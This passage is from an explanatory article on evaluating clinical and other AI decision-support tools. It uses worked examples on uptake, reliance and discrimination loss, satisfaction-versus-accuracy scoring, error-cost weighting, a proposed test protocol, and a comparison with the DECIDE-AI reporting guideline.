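- Tool A: 0.70 × 320 + 0.30 × 425 = 351.5
- Tool B: 0.95 × 330 + 0.05 × 425 = 334.75

Tool B's decision value is therefore 90.25 and Tool A's is 73.5, so the hospital should choose Tool B, even though Tool A gives slightly better advice. Tool A would be the better choice if its uptake rose above about 86%. Its developer could also try simplifying the output. If that raised uptake to 95%, the simpler version would be better than the current Tool A as long as it added less than about 28 to the loss from always following the tool. To beat Tool B, it would have to add less than 10.

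The choice also depends on the cost of a miss:

| Cost of a miss | Clinicians alone | With Tool A, 70% uptake | With Tool B, 95% uptake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 325 | 304 | 258.5 |
| 10 | 425 | 351.5 | 334.75 |
| 20 | 625 | 446.5 | 487.25 |

If a miss costs 20, Tool A wins at its original uptake. The ranking reverses at a cost of about 13.

The difference between the two tools is so small that, with costs of 10 and 1, a trial would need roughly 75,000 patients per tool for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Showing that Tool B is better than no tool would take about 3,500 per group. Vickers and colleagues argue that someone who has to choose now should still choose the option with the higher expected benefit, just as a person in a hurry should take the bus route with the shorter average time. On this view, confidence intervals are mainly useful for deciding whether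 to collect more data.

### The same uptake can mean better or worse decisions

The calculation assumes that clinicians are equally likely to follow advice whether it is right or wrong. Tool A is right for 725 patients and wrong for 275. The next table keeps Tool A's uptake at about 70% but changes which advice clinicians follow.

| Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Overall uptake | Loss |
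| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 44% | 70% | 254 |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 351.5 |
| 60% | 96% | 70% | 449 |

In the top row, clinicians with Tool A do much better than clinicians with Tool B, and better than Tool A alone. In the bottom row, clinicians with Tool A do worse than they would with no tool. That could happen if Tool A's wrong advice tended to match what clinicians already believed. The table is based on the assumption that clinicians' own judgment is equally good whether the tool is right or wrong. The differences would be smaller if the tool and the clinicians tended to be wrong about the same patients.

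If clinicians' uptake of advice is unrelated to its correctness, as assumed here, their loss with the tool always falls between the tool's loss alone and their own loss without it. The combination can beat both only if clinicians have some ability to tell right advice from wrong.

A designer who aims only to get people to use a tool may make their decisions worse. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an online experiment with 292 people in which letting participants adjust an algorithm's recommendation made them more willing to use it but made the resulting predictions less accurate.

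Evaluators can also overestimate uptake by counting every decision that agrees with the tool. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a randomised trial of a risk assessment that recommends either cash bail or release without a deposit for people under arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge saw it and in 69.9% when the judge did not. Most of the apparent uptake was therefore agreement that would have occurred anyway.

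*Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models* adapts decision curves to this problem. The adapted method accounts for clinicians who act correctly without an alert, so a tool gets credit only for what it adds to usual care. This gives a lower estimate of the tool's benefit.

### Finding out what to fix

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to find out why people with a tool make worse decisions than they could. They may follow the tool too often, too rarely or in the wrong cases. The method compares their results with what a perfectly rational person could have achieved by choosing, case by case, between the human's first answer and the tool's.

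Only the cases where the tool and the person disagree matter, since when they agree, following either gives the same result. Suppose a tool and radiologists disagree about whether each of 100 scans shows a tumour. The tool is right on 45 of 50 clear scans but only 15 of 50 blurred ones, and the radiologists are right on the rest. The radiologists end up following the tool on 40 of the clear scans and 30 of the blurred ones.

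| Measure | How it works in the example | Expected right answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rational baseline | Always follow the tool, which is right more often overall | 60 |
| Rational benchmark | Follow the tool on clear scans only | 80 |
| Benchmark at the same uptake | Follow the tool on 70 scans, choosing all the clear ones first | 72 |
| Actual performance | Follow the tool on 40 clear and 30 blurred scans | 60 |

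Combining the radiologists' judgment with the tool could add at most 20 answers, the gap between the benchmark and the baseline. Reliance loss, the part of that gap lost by following the tool too often or too rarely, is (80 − 72)/20, or 40%. Discrimination loss, the part lost by following it in the wrong cases, is (72 − 60)/20, or 60%. The radiologists lose the whole gap and do no better than if they had always followed the tool.

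A high reliance loss suggests that users misjudge how good the tool is overall, so a designer could tell them its accuracy. A high discrimination loss means that users need help with individual cases, so the tool could warn them when a scan is blurred. Guo and colleagues point out that a change aimed at one loss will probably affect the other.

They tested the method on data from three earlier experiments. In the most useful example, people answered LSAT questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations had failed to help because they led people to rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues agreed that people followed the AI too often, but found that this caused very little of the loss in performance. Nearly all of it came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so telling people to trust it less would have done little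 good.

The other reanalyses were less clear-cut. In one experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than they were that even a perfectly rational person would have gained little by combining its judgments with their own. Displaying the AI's accuracy led to less discrimination loss than displaying a heatmap, and about the same reliance loss. This is surprising because overall accuracy does not indicate which answers are wrong, and it suggests that the type of loss does not always show which remedy will work. In an experiment on predicting re-arrest, people who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had less reliance loss but slightly more discrimination loss.

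The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different. For their main results, Guo and colleagues in effect used hindsight, so their rational person was right whenever either the human or the AI was. In the scan example, that would raise the benchmark from 80 to 100 and exaggerate the discrimination loss. They report that a more cautious estimate, which groups similar cases, supported the same conclusions. The method also needs people to answer before they see the tool's answer, and it doesn't suit decisions where the best answer may lie between the person's and the tool's.

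*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) applied a related measure to a task of judging faces. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value, and people's own decisions contained about 15%. When people saw the AI's predictions, their decisions contained only 30%, less than half of what the AI alone provided. The AI and the people had relied on different features, so combining them could have helped.

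### Combining satisfaction and accuracy

Companies often want one score that covers both how good a tool's advice is and how much users like it. The formula they choose can change which tool ranks first. Suppose a third tool, C, is pleasant to use but catches only 60% of ill patients and clears 80% of healthy ones. Clinicians follow its advice 95% of the time. The satisfaction figures in the table are invented.

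| | Share right | Satisfaction | Average of the two | Loss in use, if a miss costs 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool A | 72.5% | 70% | 71.3 | 351.5 |
| Tool B | 80.5% | 90% | 85.3 | 334.75 |
| Tool C | 78.0% | 98% | 88.0 | 572.25 |

A weighted sum, here a simple average, ranks Tool C first, although clinicians would do far better with no tool. Replacing the share of right answers with net benefit would make this less likely, but a weighted sum always allows satisfaction to make up for some loss of accuracy. It also counts satisfaction twice if people follow a tool more because they like it. However, a weighted sum is simple, and satisfaction is sometimes part of the goal. It is a reasonable way to score a tool that suggests recipes, because the person who enjoys the advice is also the one affected if it is bad.

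Another rule sets a minimum accuracy that a tool must meet regardless of user satisfaction. If a tool must catch at least 80% of ill patients, Tool C is excluded, and Tool B is chosen over Tool A because it has higher satisfaction. A minimum is easy to check and does not require agreement on exactly how to weight each type of error. It also protects patients, who bear the risk but usually do not rate the tool. But the result depends heavily on where the minimum is set. A minimum of 90% would also exclude Tool B, leaving the hospital with Tool A, which leads to worse decisions when a miss has a weight of 10. The rule also gives a tool no credit for exceeding the minimum.

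Scoring by decision value alone avoids both problems, since satisfaction counts only if it changes what people do. But it requires agreement on how bad each kind of error is, known outcomes and large samples. A simple calculation also leaves out the time a tool takes and the annoyance it causes. Vickers and colleagues describe a way to include them. The evaluator asks how many patients a clinician would be willing to put through a perfect test to find one ill person, and subtracts 1 divided by that number from the net benefit. If the answer is 500, the deduction is 0.002. Tool B raises net benefit by about 0.009, so it would still be worthwhile. If it were so tedious that the answer was 100, the deduction would be 0.01 and the hospital would be better off without it.

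For decisions that can seriously harm someone, combining the last two rules is probably best. The hospital would reject any tool that makes decisions worse than no tool under any plausible estimate of the harm from a miss, then choose the remaining tool with the highest decision value. Satisfaction scores would still help explain why people use or avoid a tool.

### Who sets the costs

Decision value depends on the weight given to each kind of error, so whoever sets the weights can determine which tool scores higher. A hospital that pays for the extra tests after each false alarm might give a miss a weight of 5, while patients might give it 20. Tool B is then better for the hospital and Tool A for the patients. A vendor has an interest in whichever figure favours its product. It would be fairer for clinicians and patients to agree on a range of weights before anyone sees the results.

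Vickers and colleagues recommend a tool without reservation only if it has the highest net benefit across the range of reasonable cut-offs. Otherwise, they would call its benefit unproven or limit its use to where people's preferences fall within a particular range. By that standard, neither Tool A nor Tool B is best for everyone when the harm assigned to a miss ranges from 5 to 20.

An evaluator who needs a single figure can average the loss over the range. Flores and colleagues show that the Brier score equals the expected loss averaged over all possible cost ratios, if users choose cut-offs that suit their costs. Critics had objected that this includes ratios no doctor would accept, such as those that treat an unnecessary biopsy as worse than a missed cancer. Flores and colleagues therefore developed versions of the score that cover only a plausible range. But an average can hide differences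 between tools. Over costs from 5 to 20, the average loss is about 375 with Tool A and 373 with Tool B, although the two tools suit different patients.

If a tool displays a probability so that users can apply their own cut-offs, the evaluator also has to test whether they do.

### A test protocol

These points lead to a protocol with five steps:

1. **Measure satisfaction and correctness separately.** Ask users what they think of the tool, and score their decisions against the truth. If the tool gives probabilities, score those as well. After reviewing 32 performance measures, Van Calster and colleagues recommended that developers always report the AUC, a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for people with and without the condition.
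2. **Include cases where the tool is wrong.** Use the tool's own mistakes where possible, since planted errors may be easier or harder to notice. Report results for right and wrong advice separately, then weight them by the tool's real error rate to get an overall result.
3. **Compare the person alone, the tool alone and both together.** Record each person's answer before they see the tool's, at least for some cases, so that reliance and discrimination losses can be told apart.
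4. **Ask users again after the outcome is known.** A rating given before then mostly reflects how the advice looked.
5. **Report results by stakes.** Give the numbers of misses and false alarms, and the loss at several costs, so that readers can apply their own.

It matters to compare people alone, the tool alone and the two together, because comparing the pair with only one of the others can mislead. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* argues that researchers too often compare people who have AI only with people who don't. If radiologists are right 60% of the time, a tool 80% and the two together 70%, the tool looks like a success because it raised accuracy by 10 points, but using the tool alone would have raised it by 20. According to *ComplLLM* (2026), a recent meta-analysis found that people and AI together do worse on average than the better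 of the two alone. The In-Mind article suggests that this happens because people underestimate good tools and want to feel that they have contributed.

The human is sometimes the better of the two, however. In the bail trial, seeing the AI's recommendations did not change the judge's error rate. Replacing the judge with the AI would generally have made decisions worse, mostly by imposing bail on more people who would have behaved well without it.

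Ben-Michael and colleagues made this comparison without letting the tool decide any real cases. Nobody knows how people who had to post bail would have behaved if the judge had simply released them. The court can therefore count the people released who then miss court or offend, but not the people given bail who would have behaved well. The number of these uncounted errors equals everyone who would have behaved well if released, minus those who were released and did. Because the trial randomized whether the judge saw the recommendation, that unknown total should be about the same with and without it, so it cancels out when researchers subtract one error rate from the other. For the tool alone, the method gives only a range of possible error rates. Hospitals that treat everyone a tool flags can't observe how those patients would have done untreated, so this design could be useful there too.

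### How the protocol compares with DECIDE-AI

Medicine already has a guideline, DECIDE-AI, for reporting early tests of AI decision support with real patients. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) published it as *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*. A group of 151 experts from 18 countries agreed on its 27 items, 17 of which are specific to AI.

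| Step in the protocol | What DECIDE-AI asks researchers to report |
| --- | --- |
| Satisfaction and correctness | A usability evaluation, the main results, and how often and why users disagreed with the tool or changed their minds |
| Wrong advice | Significant errors, with their rate, causes and possible effects on patients, but no deliberate test of them |
| Three-way comparison | Results for a comparison group, if there is one |
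| Asking users again | How users' performance changed with experience, but no second rating after outcomes |
| Results by stakes | Results for subgroups, but no costs or cut-offs |

DECIDE-AI covers how people use a tool well, but it covers the value of the resulting decisions much less. Some gaps are deliberate. Vasey and colleagues considered comparison groups unnecessary in many early studies, which are usually too small to show whether a tool works. They left out users' trust because researchers have no agreed way to measure it. They also stress that the guideline is for reporting studies, not conducting them, so a badly designed trial could satisfy every item.

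Few researchers seem to report even these basics. In *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues (2025) checked 19 early studies of AI for diagnosing this eye disease against the reporting guideline. On average, the studies met 84.7% of the general items but only 30.3% of the AI-specific ones. None reported a usability evaluation, how much clinicians had used the tool, or what errors it had made. This is a somewhat unfair test, since many of the studies came out before the guideline. The reviewers also counted any study in which patients had given informed consent as an early clinical evaluation, so some of the tools may never have advised a clinician.

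More recent work covers parts of the protocol. The radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues comes closest, covering most of the first three steps. Bean and colleagues also made the three-way comparison. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral*, a 2026 heart study, is a good example of how to report results by stakes. It reports the consequences per 1,000 patients at cut-offs of 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 30%, but calculates them from the model's predictions rather than from decisions that doctors made with its help.

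Even that much is unusual in some fields. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of machine learning in heart surgery, found that few studies include a decision curve and that most published models come with no evidence that they would improve decisions. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, a 2026 review of cancer treatment, recommends that researchers record from the start how clinicians check and override a model's advice, without waiting to establish its accuracy first.

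None of these studies seems to have had users rate the same advice again once they knew the outcome. The Kenyan trial by Agweyu and colleagues could have added this second rating with little extra work, because it already recorded whether treatment had failed after 14 days.
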